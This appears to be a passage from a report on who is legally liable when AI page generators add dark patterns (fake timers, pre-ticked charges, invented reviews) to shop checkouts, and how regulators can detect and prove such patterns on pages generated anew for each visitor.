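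EU law may cover the tool supplier, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also binds anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf. British law has a similar rule.

Two CJEU judgments suggest where the boundary lies. In *RLvS* (2013), a German newspaper publisher printed sponsored articles without the advertising label that national law required. The court accepted that the Directive can apply to a trader and to a company acting for it, but held that it did not apply to this publisher, because the articles promoted other companies' products and not the newspaper. In *Tiketa* (2022), a case under the Consumer Rights Directive, the court held that an agency that had sold a ticket for an event that was later cancelled could count as a trader alongside the organiser.

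A supplier that sells the shoe shop a page-writing tool resembles the publisher more than the ticket agency, because it doesn't deal with the shop's customers and may never learn what the shop sells. There is a stronger argument for comparing a testing platform to the ticket agency if it runs the live checkout, decides which version each visitor sees and takes a share of the revenue. That platform carries out part of the sale for the shop. The CJEU does not appear to have decided such a case.

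National law can add liability for helping with an unfair practice. In Germany, a company that knowingly assists another's unfair practice can be liable as an accomplice, but this would not cover a supplier that did not know about the shoe shop's clock.

Britain has a more direct rule for one kind of dark pattern, the fake consumer review. The 2024 Act bans these reviews and also bans offering traders services that facilitate them. A company that advertises a tool for writing customer reviews would clearly be at risk. It is less clear whether the ban covers a general page builder that fills an empty space with an invented testimonial. The builder helps to produce a fake review, but the supplier could argue that its service is for making pages and that the review was only a placeholder.

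### Rytr and the means to deceive

Under an older American doctrine known as "means and instrumentalities", a supplier can breach Section 5 of the FTC Act by giving others the means to deceive consumers. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a manufacturer sold underwear with labels that suggested it was wool, although some of it contained very little. The shops understood the labels, but their customers did not. The Supreme Court held that the FTC could act against the manufacturer.

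The FTC applied this idea to generative AI in its case against Rytr, which sold a writing assistant. According to the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the product had more than 40 tools for tasks ranging from essays to song lyrics. One tool wrote consumer reviews from a user's prompt, and the FTC alleged that it added specific details the user had not supplied. Rytr did not post the reviews itself.

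According to the FTC's *Rytr Order*, the agency's original complaint alleged that Rytr had supplied the means to deceive consumers, and that it was unfair to offer a service that could generate numerous reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled without admitting liability, as Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI* (2025) explains. The settlement banned Rytr from offering any service dedicated to, or promoted as, generating customer reviews or testimonials.

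Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented in the FTC's case against Rytr. According to the National Law Review, they objected that Rytr had made no representation to consumers and that the FTC's theory could apply equally to pencils, paper, printers and word processors. They argued that a supplier should be liable only if it has the necessary knowledge.

Their view prevailed in December 2025, a year after the FTC had finalised the order. Ferguson was by then the agency's chairman, and the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside with Rytr's consent. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC concluded that the complaint had not properly alleged a breach of Section 5, and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI policy.

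Under the FTC's current approach, a supplier is liable only if it "knows, or has reason to know" that customers will use its product unlawfully, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block*. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes the FTC's focus shifting from technology that people could misuse to the misuse itself, such as publishing fake reviews. The FTC would therefore look first at the shoe shop.

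The comparison with pencils is a good argument against the original Rytr order, because someone who asks for a review of a product they have never used already intends to deceive. It works less well for interface generators, which, unlike a pencil, can add a testimonial the user never asked for. In the sneaker experiment, participants asked for a more effective page and ChatGPT made up customers. When the tool introduces the deception, the supplier can't blame only the user.

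A page builder is a much more general product than a review writer, and most of what it produces is lawful. An agency that gave up its case against a dedicated review tool is unlikely to bring a harder one against a page builder, and would need evidence that the supplier had reason to know about a specific problem.

Complaints could provide that evidence. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), fraudsters had used a company's website for creating and sending cheques to draw cheques on strangers' accounts. A federal appeals court held that the company's own conduct was unfair because it had kept running the service without adequate checks, although it had reason to know about the fraud. A supplier that receives hundreds of complaints about the same membership panel, from customers of many different shops, would be in a similar position. But a supplier whose tool writes a new panel for each shop may never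 receive complaints that look alike.

Regulators can also pursue a supplier over what it promises its own customers. In 2025 accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million after the FTC alleged that it had falsely claimed its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines. A supplier that advertised "legally compliant checkouts" and delivered pre-ticked boxes would face the same kind of case. The FTC would not need the means-and-instrumentalities theory, because the supplier itself would have made the false claim.

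### Contract terms and indemnities

The shoe shop might instead try to recover its losses from the supplier. SCL's *When AI Acts* points out that the shop would still be liable to regulators, so a contract can only determine who bears the cost afterwards.

A small business that uses a generated design is usually the one that answers for it. Standard terms for generative AI services commonly make the customer responsible for checking the output and limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid over the previous year. Where suppliers offer an indemnity (a promise to cover the customer's losses), it often covers only copyright and similar claims.

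Suppose the shop pays €30 a month for its generator, and 120 people join the shoe club by mistake at €5 a month. After a year the shop owes them €7,200 in refunds. If the supplier's liability is capped at a year's fees, the shop could recover at most €360 from it, or 5% of the refunds.

A large retailer can negotiate better terms with the tool supplier, such as a warranty that the tool won't produce preselected charges and an indemnity if it does. But a court might refuse to enforce the indemnity for a consumer-law fine. In *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a supermarket chain recover a competition penalty from its former directors and employees, because the law had placed the penalty on the company itself. Refunds to customers are easier to pass on.

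Where English law governs the contract, small firms have some protection, because a court can disregard an unreasonable limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms. But to use this protection, a shop would have to sue a software company over a few thousand pounds, and the supplier would reply that the owner had agreed to check the pages.

### Product liability and lost money

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive seems at first to suit this problem. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

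The difficulty is that the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work. Its preamble excludes "pure economic loss", which means losing money without any injury or damage to property. The price of a €5 membership that someone joined by mistake and the extra cost of shoes bought in a hurry are both pure economic loss.

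A "defect" also means a lack of safety, and a misleading button is not unsafe in the ordinary sense. The case would be more plausible if a generator invented the claim that a face cream contained no nut oil, and an allergic customer relied on it and fell ill. There would then at least be an injury. The supplier could still argue that the fault lay in the information on the page, which the directive does not treat as a product.

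The shop could not recover its refunds under the directive, which allows only individuals to claim. Britain's equivalent, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, also covers injury and damage to private property but not purely financial loss. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on reform in October 2026 with *Product liability*.

Product liability does almost nothing about dark patterns. This limit is deliberate, because consumer and contract law normally deal with lost money. For dark patterns, however, those laws deal mainly with the trader.

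### The model developer

The developer of the underlying model is further from the customer than the tool supplier is, so every route described so far is harder to use against it. The developer doesn't act for the shoe shop or know its name. The comparison with pencils and paper is also stronger, because the model can write poetry and debug software too. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, the developer could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, but only for the same kinds of damage.

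Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. They must also give information about the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build it into their own AI systems. In principle, this could include a known tendency to add dark patterns to checkout pages. But the information goes to the tool supplier, not the shop, and the duties do not require the supplier to act on it for shoppers' benefit.

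Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to things such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, includes harmful manipulation among these risks. Its focus is on manipulation that distorts the behaviour of large populations or of people making high-stakes decisions. If a model added deceptive designs to millions of sites, its developer might have to investigate, but a single shop's customers could not use this duty to get their money back.

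In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. Courts could have presumed in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

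Unlike the product liability rules, the proposal could have applied to financial loss where national law allowed such claims, but it would have been little use against the shoe club panel. A generator for shop pages is not normally a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The customer would also have had to show that the developer had breached a duty of care meant to prevent that kind of loss, and it is not obvious which duty that would be. The courts would then have had to trace a €5 charge back through the shop and the supplier to the model.

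A developer can't rely on this distance when it shows its model's output directly to the public. In June 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). The summaries had linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google was liable because it presented the text to readers, not because it had trained the model. By the same reasoning, a shop that put such text on its own page would be making the statement.

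### Whom people blame

People overwhelmingly blame the company or its designers for dark patterns in ordinary interfaces. *The Siren Song of LLMs* found less agreement about language models. The researchers showed 34 people eleven conversations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and asked who was responsible for the manipulation.

When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model, two the user and two nobody. When a chatbot supplied academic references it appeared to have invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. In a scenario about excessive flattery, six blamed the user, and one of them said that users "just blindly trust" the model. Another participant thought a disclaimer put the company "in a grey area".

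The study examined conversation, and its participants were mostly young. A generated checkout differs because the customer may not know that a language model was involved. A customer who finds an unexpected charge from a shoe shop will probably blame the shop. The shop's owner is more likely than the customer to blame the model, although most participants in the sneaker experiment held themselves responsible.

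Public opinion is a poor guide to who should be liable, because blaming the model gives consumers no remedy. A model has no money to refund, and a court order can bind only the people and companies behind it.

### Arguments over who should pay

Economists who study liability often assign it to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 shops use a supplier's default checkout, which has a pre-ticked box. The supplier could remove the box in a day for perhaps €500. If each shop owner spent half an hour finding and unticking it, with time worth €20 an hour, the total cost would be €10,000, and some owners would still miss it.

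The owner can deal with false stock figures more cheaply than the supplier can, so the argument supports dividing responsibility by type of design. It also counts against making the supplier liable for everything, since owners with no liability would have little reason to check their pages.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of British MPs and peers, has made a similar argument about AI in general. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. These businesses often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks. The committee wanted responsibility to fall on those best able to prevent harm. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and deployers, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and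 peers*.

The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and access to remedies, where a deployer may be unable to examine a system's inner workings. A deceptive checkout is easier to examine, because an owner who can't read the code can still place a test order and see whether a vase or a membership appears in the basket. The committee's argument is most persuasive for platforms that keep changing the page, because no test order can cover every version.

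Profit is a clearer reason to hold the trader responsible. In the shoe club example, the 120 mistaken members bring in €600 a month, all of which goes to the shop if the supplier charges a flat fee. It seems fair for the shop to return that money even if its owner did nothing wrong, because otherwise an innocent mistake would leave the trader better off than honest selling.

The strongest reason for caution about holding suppliers liable is the effect on general-purpose tools. A supplier liable for every misleading page would probably block its tool from writing any discount offers, reviews or urgent messages, including true ones. Small shops would lose most, since they can't afford a designer. The original Rytr order had a similar effect, because it banned the whole review-writing service even though a genuine customer might want help wording an honest opinion.

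This objection is much weaker against a narrow duty. Nobody loses a useful feature if a generator stops adding preselected charges to checkouts. Compliance would also cost little, because a simple automated check can find a preselected charge in the finished code.

*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper by Christoph Busch for the European think tank CERRE, examines AI agents that shop for consumers. Busch finds that existing EU rules give little guidance on how the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader should share the loss when an agent makes a bad purchase. He warns that this uncertainty discourages consumers from trusting agents and companies from offering them. In Britain, a CMA policy paper lists accepting liability for an agent's actions among the safeguards for businesses that offer agents, according to the law firm Ashurst. Consumers are better off when the harm comes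 from a generated page, because the trader is almost always liable. It is unclear whether the trader can recover any of the cost from the tool supplier or the model developer.

The case for shared liability is strongest when the supplier promises higher conversion. Suppose a platform promises the shoe shop 30% more sales. In the earlier invented test, the deceptive page sold 30% more than the honest one, so the supplier would have kept its promise, but only through purchases that customers made by mistake. The supplier chose the measure of success, ran the test and could see which version won, while the shop's owner may have seen only the sales figure.

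Under joint liability, a misled customer could claim the whole loss from either company without needing to know who had written the page. The two companies would then divide the loss according to their share of the blame. A supplier could avoid most of the risk by adding a measure of harm to its tests, as Tannenbaum's trial did with returns. But suppliers would raise their prices to cover the claims, so careful shops would help pay for claims caused by careless ones.

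This burden seems reasonable for platforms that control the live page and promise results, but it is harder to justify for a tool that writes one page on request and receives no information about what happens to the page afterwards.

### A florist with a default template

Suppose a British florist makes a site with an AI website builder. The default checkout adds a £6 vase to every order through a pre-ticked box. She chooses the colours, uploads her photographs and publishes the site. In the first month, 80 customers leave the box ticked.

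The florist is liable. Under the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, a trader needs the customer's express consent for an extra payment, and a pre-ticked box doesn't provide it. She must refund all 80 customers, £480 in total, including any who were happy with the vase. Her good faith doesn't affect the refunds, but it should make a fine unlikely, especially if she fixes the page promptly.

The supplier wrote the template and could correct it for everyone, but it sells to florists, not to people buying flowers. It could argue that it sells software and does not act on a florist's behalf, and her contract probably limits her claim against it to a year's fees. The model developer is even further removed from the buyer, and may have had nothing to do with a template that the supplier's staff wrote by hand.

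In the United States, the FTC would have a better argument against this supplier than it had against Rytr. Rytr's review tool could produce honest or dishonest reviews depending on the user, whereas this supplier's template preselects a charge on every site that uses it unchanged. The supplier has reason to know that, since it chose the default.

The rules make the right party responsible for the refund. They do less to prevent further cases, because if a regulator acts only against the florist, every other shop using the template still has the same box. The regulator could fix this most quickly by persuading the supplier to change the template, even without a clear power to order the change.

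### A retailer that switches off the warnings

Suppose a furniture retailer uses a platform that checks its own designs. The platform warns that a countdown clock restarts for each visitor and prompts the retailer to enter the real end date of the offer. The marketing manager finds the warnings a nuisance and turns them off in the settings, and the clock runs for six months.

Even without the warnings, the retailer would have been liable for a misleading clock, but now it has lost its best arguments. It can't claim professional diligence, since it disabled the check that would have been evidence of it. In the EU, an authority could more easily show that the clock was meant to rush customers, as the blacklist entry on false time limits requires. In the United States, the warnings would help the FTC prove the dishonesty it must show to get refunds under Section 5 alone. The manager might also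 be personally liable, having taken part in the practice and ignored what the platform reported.

The supplier's position is more awkward. It did more than most suppliers by looking for the problem and telling its customer. But the warning also proves that its software had identified the clock as baseless, and the platform went on showing it. Under the FTC's current standard, a supplier with no detector could more convincingly claim that it had no reason to know.

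Such a rule would discourage suppliers from building warnings. It would make more sense to count a clear warning in the supplier's favour and ask what the supplier did next. For a countdown clock, it might be enough to require the retailer to enter an end date before turning the warning off, because the supplier can't be sure the offer is false. A preselected charge is unlawful whatever the facts of the business, so the supplier has no good reason to let the retailer turn the warning off.

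The model developer would have little to answer for in this case, since the supplier's check caught the design and a person chose to ignore the warning. The most useful evidence would be the platform's record of the warning, when someone disabled it and which account they used, if the supplier had kept that record.

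## Finding and proving dark patterns in pages that change for each visitor

Consumer authorities have rarely needed a company's records to find a dark pattern, because the design was on a page anyone could open and photograph. France's data protection authority could judge Google's cookie banner by counting clicks, and Judge Chun needed only images of Amazon's checkout to find a breach of ROSCA. That approach may fail if software composes a different page for each visitor.

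### How regulators sweep the web

The European Commission coordinates "sweeps", in which national authorities in the EU check many sites for the same problems over the same period, then ask the traders responsible to correct their pages. In the 2022 sweep, authorities from 25 countries checked 399 online shops for fake countdown timers, designs that steer customers towards one choice, and hidden information. According to the European Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023), they found at least one of these on 148 sites, or 37%. Fake timers appeared on 42 sites.

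The authorities tested timers in essentially the same way as the 2019 crawl, by checking whether the offer was still available after the timer ran out. An inspector can do this with a browser and some waiting, provided the site shows the same offer on the next visit.

Discounts take more work to check, because under EU rules they are measured from the lowest price of the previous 30 days. For Black Friday 2022 the Commission gave 13 national authorities a tool that followed the prices of 16,000 products on 176 sites. One shop advertised a product at €23.99, 40% below its earlier price of €39.99. But it had sold the product for €27.99 within the previous 30 days, so the true discount was 14%. This method works only if a shop shows every visitor the same price on a given day.

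The most recent sweep covered 314 traders during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. The European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026) reports that 18% used pressure such as low-stock messages or countdown timers, and that more than half of those cases were misleading. About 36% tried to add optional items to customers' baskets, and two in five of those traders did so without clearly asking for consent.

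The 76% figure for possible dark patterns comes from a 2024 international sweep of 642 subscription sites and apps. The FTC notes that the sweep did not determine whether the designs were unlawful. A parallel sweep by privacy authorities put the figure at 97% of 1,010 sites and apps, but it also counted problems with privacy policies. Because 89% of the policies were very long or hard to read, the 97% figure is a poor guide to how common deceptive checkouts are.

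The Global Privacy Enforcement Network's *GPEN Sweep 2024* (2024) reports that staff imitated ordinary consumers and filled in a standard questionnaire. It acknowledges that this approach misses algorithms that steer users, and that short visits rarely catch prompts that recur over time. Different authorities may also have examined different versions of the same site. This matters little when most versions are alike, but a runtime-generated interface may produce a new version on every visit.

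### How many visits an inspector would need

Suppose the shoe shop's software shows a false countdown clock in 2% of sessions, at random. The chance that an inspector sees it at least once in *n* independent visits is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This reaches 95% at 149 visits. The table gives the number for other rates, and the time needed at five minutes a visit.

| Share of sessions with the clock | Visits for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time |
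|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 12 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

Checking 314 traders at 149 visits each would take 46,786 visits and about 3,900 hours. Split among 25 authorities, that is roughly a month's work for one person in each. The sweep would be much more work but still possible, and software could make most of the visits.

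The harder problem is that the visits may not be independent. Testing platforms commonly store a cookie in the visitor's browser so that the same person keeps seeing the same version. An inspector who reloads the page 149 times may see the same version every time.

Random visits can miss a targeted dark pattern entirely. Suppose the software shows the clock only to people on phones who abandoned a basket the week before, perhaps 2% of visitors. An inspector who starts every visit with an empty browsing history will never be one of them, even after 10,000 visits. One visit with the right history would reveal the clock, but the inspector has to guess what that history is. Four types of device, ten shopping histories and 25 regions already make 1,000 combinations, and the software may respond to a characteristic the inspector didn't think to vary.

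A company can also hide a design from inspectors on purpose. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers, and had shown them a fake version of the app.

An inspector who sees the clock still has to prove that it is false. The 2022 test depends on returning to the same offer, but at a rate of 2% the next visit will probably show a page with no clock. The inspector would do better to leave the original page open and film it until the time runs out. If the clock restarts, the recording is good evidence. If the offer disappears instead, the inspector must find out whether the next visitor gets the same price.

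One sighting can be enough to prove a breach, since the CJEU held in *UPC* that misinforming a single customer can be a misleading practice. But the size of a fine depends partly on how many people the practice affected. If an inspector sees the clock in three of 149 random visits, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 5.8%, or between about 40 and 580 people for a shop with 10,000 visitors.

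Customers' screenshots can help, because customers have the real browsing histories that inspectors lack. But a trader could dispute a screenshot's authenticity by arguing that a browser extension or an image editor had produced the page. In the *SusBench* test, Guo and colleagues used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into sites, and 25 of the 29 participants believed the patterns came from the sites.

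### Records that could replace the screenshot

The most reliable evidence would come from the software that made the page. Each kind of record would help with a different part of a case:

| Record | What it could help to prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of each page served, with its code | What a particular customer saw | Why the software produced it |
| The prompts, including the supplier's system prompt | What the trader and the supplier asked for | Whether anyone noticed what came back |
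| The objective and any limits on it | What the software was trying to increase | Whether it did so by misleading people |
| Test results | How much a design changed sales | How many of the extra sales were mistaken |
| Warnings and changes to settings | What the trader or supplier knew | Problems that the software did not detect |

The most important evidence is a copy of the page itself. The prompt can't replace it, because a language model given the same prompt again may well write a different page, and the supplier may have replaced the model in the meantime. The copy also needs to include the page's scripts, because a screenshot of a countdown timer at 09:42 doesn't show whether the timer will restart.

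Storage should not be a serious obstacle. If a compressed page takes up 50 kilobytes, 10,000 visits a month produce half a gigabyte, or six gigabytes a year. The software could save even more space by storing each distinct button or banner once and recording which visitors received it.

Privacy is a better objection, because a log of what each person saw, and of the traits that led the software to show it, is personal data and may be quite revealing. To reduce this risk, a shop could file pages under random session numbers and delete them after a fixed period. A customer who complains could use an order number to find the right session.

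An authority could also test the generator directly with simulated customers. An inspector would enter a shopper's history, such as a basket abandoned last week, into the software and examine the page it produced, instead of trying to pass as that shopper. This makes it practical to try thousands of profiles. The supplier would have to provide access, and the authority would need to compare the results with stored pages, in case the software treats real visitors differently.

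### What authorities can already demand

The Digital Services Act gives regulators some of the strongest investigative powers. The Commission can inspect the premises of a very large online platform (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), order it to keep documents, and make it explain its algorithms and how it tests them. National regulators can demand information from smaller platforms and inspect them, but neither they nor the Commission can use these powers on the shoe shop's own site.

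The EU's 2017 regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities gives them powers that can help prove dark patterns in pages that change for each visitor. When they investigate cross-border infringements, they can demand relevant data in any format, inspect a trader's premises and buy goods under a false identity. They can also demand information from other companies, so the supplier of an interface generator may have to hand over its logs even if it isn't liable for the page.

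This is harder if the supplier has no office in the EU. The package that includes the Digital Fairness Act would require non-EU companies to appoint a legal representative to deal with authorities, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). A separate regulation in the same package would give the Commission its own powers to investigate, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains.

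The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also helps with facts that only the trader knows. Under Article 12, a court or authority can require a trader to provide evidence that a factual claim is accurate, where appropriate in the circumstances. If the evidence is missing or inadequate, the court or authority can treat the claim as false. An authority could therefore require the shoe shop to produce its stock figures for the day it displayed "Only 2 left". But the authority must first show that the shop displayed those words, and Article 12 doesn't help with that.

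American law has a similar rule. The FTC expects a seller to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, and a shop whose software invents a stock figure lacks that basis even if the figure happens to be right.

The FTC can also demand documents before it sues, using a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Once a lawsuit begins, pre-trial discovery lets each side obtain relevant documents and data from the other, within limits that depend on what is at stake. These powers can uncover evidence such as Amazon's internal experiments, but they cannot recover a page that nobody saved.

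A company in the United States must preserve relevant data once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If its software overwrote last year's pages before anyone complained, a court will usually have no reason to punish the company. A court can impose the most severe penalties for lost electronic evidence, such as telling a jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable to the company, only with proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of it.

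No general rule in the EU, Britain or the United States requires a shop to keep a copy of every page it shows. Some narrower rules come close:

- For consent under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines suggest keeping a copy of the information the person saw, and reject general evidence that the site was correctly configured.
- The EU's Consumer Rights Directive makes traders prove that they gave customers the required information. They must also send a lasting confirmation of the contract, though not a copy of the page that led to it.
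- California's automatic renewal law requires businesses to keep proof of a subscriber's consent for at least three years, or until a year after the contract ends if that is later.
- The US Telemarketing Sales Rule requires telephone sellers to keep each substantially different script for five years.

The telemarketing rule is the closest model for generated pages, because it requires records of the sales message as well as the customer's agreement. The AI Act's logging requirements apply only to high-risk systems, so they would rarely help here.

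ECC-Net, the network of European Consumer Centres that advises people on cross-border purchases, wants the Digital Fairness Act to go further for subscriptions by requiring traders to document their customers' consent and presuming there was no valid consent unless the trader proves otherwise. It argues that consumers find it hard to prove they did not knowingly agree, especially after a misleading interface, and that many authorities lack the resources to prove it for them.

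The same approach would suit pages that change for each visitor. If a customer gives a credible account of a false clock and the shop cannot produce the page it served, a court could accept that account. Without a rule like this, a company that deletes its logs is in a stronger position than one that keeps them. The platform that generates the pages should probably have to store them, since a shop owner may have no access to old versions. A tool that writes one fixed page would need to keep far fewer records, because the owner already has the file.

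### How automatic detectors work

If authorities kept every page, they would have far more material than people could read and would need software to search it. The simplest detectors use only text. In *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022), Yada and colleagues trained language classifiers on phrases from the 2019 crawl by Mathur and colleagues, together with ordinary text from shopping sites. The best classifier sorted 97.5% of the phrases correctly. However, text-only detectors cannot detect visual differences, such as one button being ten times the size of another.

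Image-based detectors look for dark patterns in screenshots. UIGuard, which Jieshan Chen and other researchers presented in 2023, finds the buttons, icons and words on a phone screen, notes properties such as colour and size, and compares them with rules for known dark patterns. It had a precision of 0.82, meaning that 82% of the dark patterns it reported were real, and a recall of 0.77, meaning that it found 77% of those present. AidUI, a similar system that Mansur and colleagues published the same year, had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.67. The two teams used different test images, so the scores do not show which system is better.

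A large language model can analyze a page's code as well as a screenshot of it, so it may detect the script that makes a countdown clock restart, which no screenshot would show. It can also interpret confusing wording, such as a choice between "I want no notification" and "I do not want no notification", an example from *SusBench*.

A detector that uses both code and screenshots can still make mistakes. Guo and colleagues gave some AI agents plain screenshots and others screenshots with the clickable elements marked. The marks made a faint close button on pop-ups easier to find. But on some disguised advertisements, the marked area left out the small word "Advertisement" above the button, and agents treated the button as part of the site. A detector should therefore examine the whole screenshot as well as the separate elements.

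Precision also depends on how common dark patterns are. Suppose half of 1,000 test pages contain one, and a detector that classifies whole pages matches UIGuard's scores. It catches 385 of the 500 bad pages and wrongly flags about 85 of the 500 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 17%. If an authority runs it at the same rates on 10,000 stored pages, of which only 2% contain a dark pattern, it catches 154 of the 200 bad pages but also flags about 1,670 clean ones. Only about one alarm in twelve is correct. Staff would have to read some 1,800 pages instead of 10,000, but an alarm on its own would be very weak evidence that a page contains a dark pattern.

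### Claims whose truth lies outside the page

A detector can recognise the message "Only 2 left", but it cannot check it against the seller's stock. The text classifier's 97.5% accuracy measures only how well it recognises the typical language of dark patterns. In the latest EU sweep, more than half of the pressure-selling cases were misleading, which suggests that a substantial minority were not. A detector that flagged every low-stock message and timer as unlawful could therefore be wrong nearly half the time.

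Repeated visits can settle some of these claims, as the Commission's price-tracking tool did for discounts. An inspector can also try to order three pairs of shoes when the page shows only two left. If the shop accepts the order and promptly delivers all three, the claim looks false, though the shop might have restocked that morning. For most stock claims, the authority will need the trader's own figures.

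The trader's software is much better placed than an outside inspector to check messages about low stock. A page generator that can read the shop's stock system could take the number from there and omit the message when there is none, so the model would have no opportunity to invent one. Requiring an end date for every countdown clock would likewise keep the model from inventing a deadline. A supplier can build both checks into its tool, whereas an inspector can't impose them from a browser.

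### Filters before publication and repairs afterwards

Suppliers can use detectors to block dark patterns before customers see them. With the scores from the example of 1,000 test pages, a filter would remove 385 of the 500 bad pages and let through the other 115, along with about 415 clean ones. The share of pages with a dark pattern would fall from 50% to 22%. But if the platform then optimises for sales, it may send most of its traffic to the 115 bad pages that the filter missed.

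A supplier can reduce this risk by using fixed rules wherever the design allows, as with pre-ticked boxes and missing close buttons. Its software can also click through the finished page to catch behaviour that is hard to see in the code. Judgments about emphasis and pressure are less certain, so a person should probably review the best-selling versions, since most customers will see those.

Customers can also use detectors. A browser extension could untick boxes, enlarge a faint decline link or remove a countdown clock before the page appears. Guo and colleagues cite research in which generative models repaired some dark patterns in this way on fairly simple sites. Their own extension added dark patterns to 55 live sites, which shows that software can alter real shopping pages convincingly. But each good alteration took about half an hour of human work to design and check. A tool that repairs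 unfamiliar pages instantly would have to work without that human help, and the GPT-4o repairs that Chen and colleagues describe succeeded less than half the time.

Such a tool might remove a true stock warning along with the false ones, or break the checkout. It also protects only those who install it, who are probably not the people most likely to fall for a dark pattern. It might be most valuable to an authority as a source of evidence. If thousands of volunteers let their extensions save the original page before changing it, the authority would receive pages made for real profiles, including profiles its inspectors could never guess. But the volunteers would have to trust somebody with a record of their shopping.

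### AI agents as test shoppers

AI agents that operate a browser could make the 149 visits cheaply, each with a different shopping history. Two studies examined how such agents respond to dark patterns. Guo and colleagues gave five agents the same kinds of shopping tasks they gave their human participants. The table shows how often each group avoided the dark pattern. For groups with several agents, it gives the lowest and highest results.

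| Dark pattern | People | Agents with page elements marked | Agents with plain screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 17.6% | 8.3–8.6% | 9.4–14.7% |
| Preselected option | 44.1% | 13.3–36.7% | 18.8–24.1% |
| Trick wording | 46.7% | 42.9–52.3% | 34.1–44.1% |
| Disguised advertisement | 60.0% | 45.2–69.0% | 83.9% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86.2% | 93.1–100% | 65.5% |
| All nine types | 67.5% | 63.8–68.3% | 62.4–63.7% |

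The overall rates are close, and Guo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people and any agent on any single type. But each cell had only a few dozen trials, so they could easily have missed a difference. The agents' low scores on preselected options, for example, may reflect a real weakness. The scores for hidden information also depend on a strict rule that failed anyone who never clicked to see an extra fee.

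Ersoy and colleagues tested six agents on four sites they built, running each agent three times in each of 88 situations with a single dark pattern. The dark patterns succeeded 41% of the time on average, from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. The two agents that fell for the most dark patterns were also among the best at finishing their tasks, apparently because they clicked through whatever stood in their way. Detailed instructions for avoiding a particular dark pattern reduced the agents' susceptibility by only about 32% on average.

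An agent that falls for dark patterns can still collect evidence, because it only has to reach the checkout and save what it finds for a person to judge later. Ersoy and colleagues' software recorded every click, scroll and keystroke, the part of the page it affected and the time between actions, along with a video of the session. Such a record would let a court see a membership being added to the basket without any request for it. Their test sites gave each button a permanent label, which made the logs easy to check automatically, but software that rewrites a page for every visitor might label its buttons differently each time.

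A visit in which the agent finds no dark pattern is harder to interpret, because the agent may have failed before reaching one. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of failed tasks in which agents had avoided the dark pattern, and saw that some had got stuck in loops at a pop-up and others had given up before the deceptive step. An authority would therefore need to count only visits that reached the checkout towards its 149. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current agents are much better at completing long tasks, so fewer visits should fail this way. Sites can also block agents, and Guo and colleagues had to leave out shops whose tests for human visitors did so.

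Using an agent's mistakes to estimate how many customers a page would mislead is much riskier. The human participants in *SusBench* were aged 18 to 37, well educated and used to shopping online. Guo and colleagues caution that agents do not get emotional, tired or distracted as real shoppers do, and they recommend checking agents' results against data from people. Earlier research they cite found older and less educated consumers more susceptible to some dark patterns, and it is unclear whether an agent told to behave like such a person would make the same mistakes.
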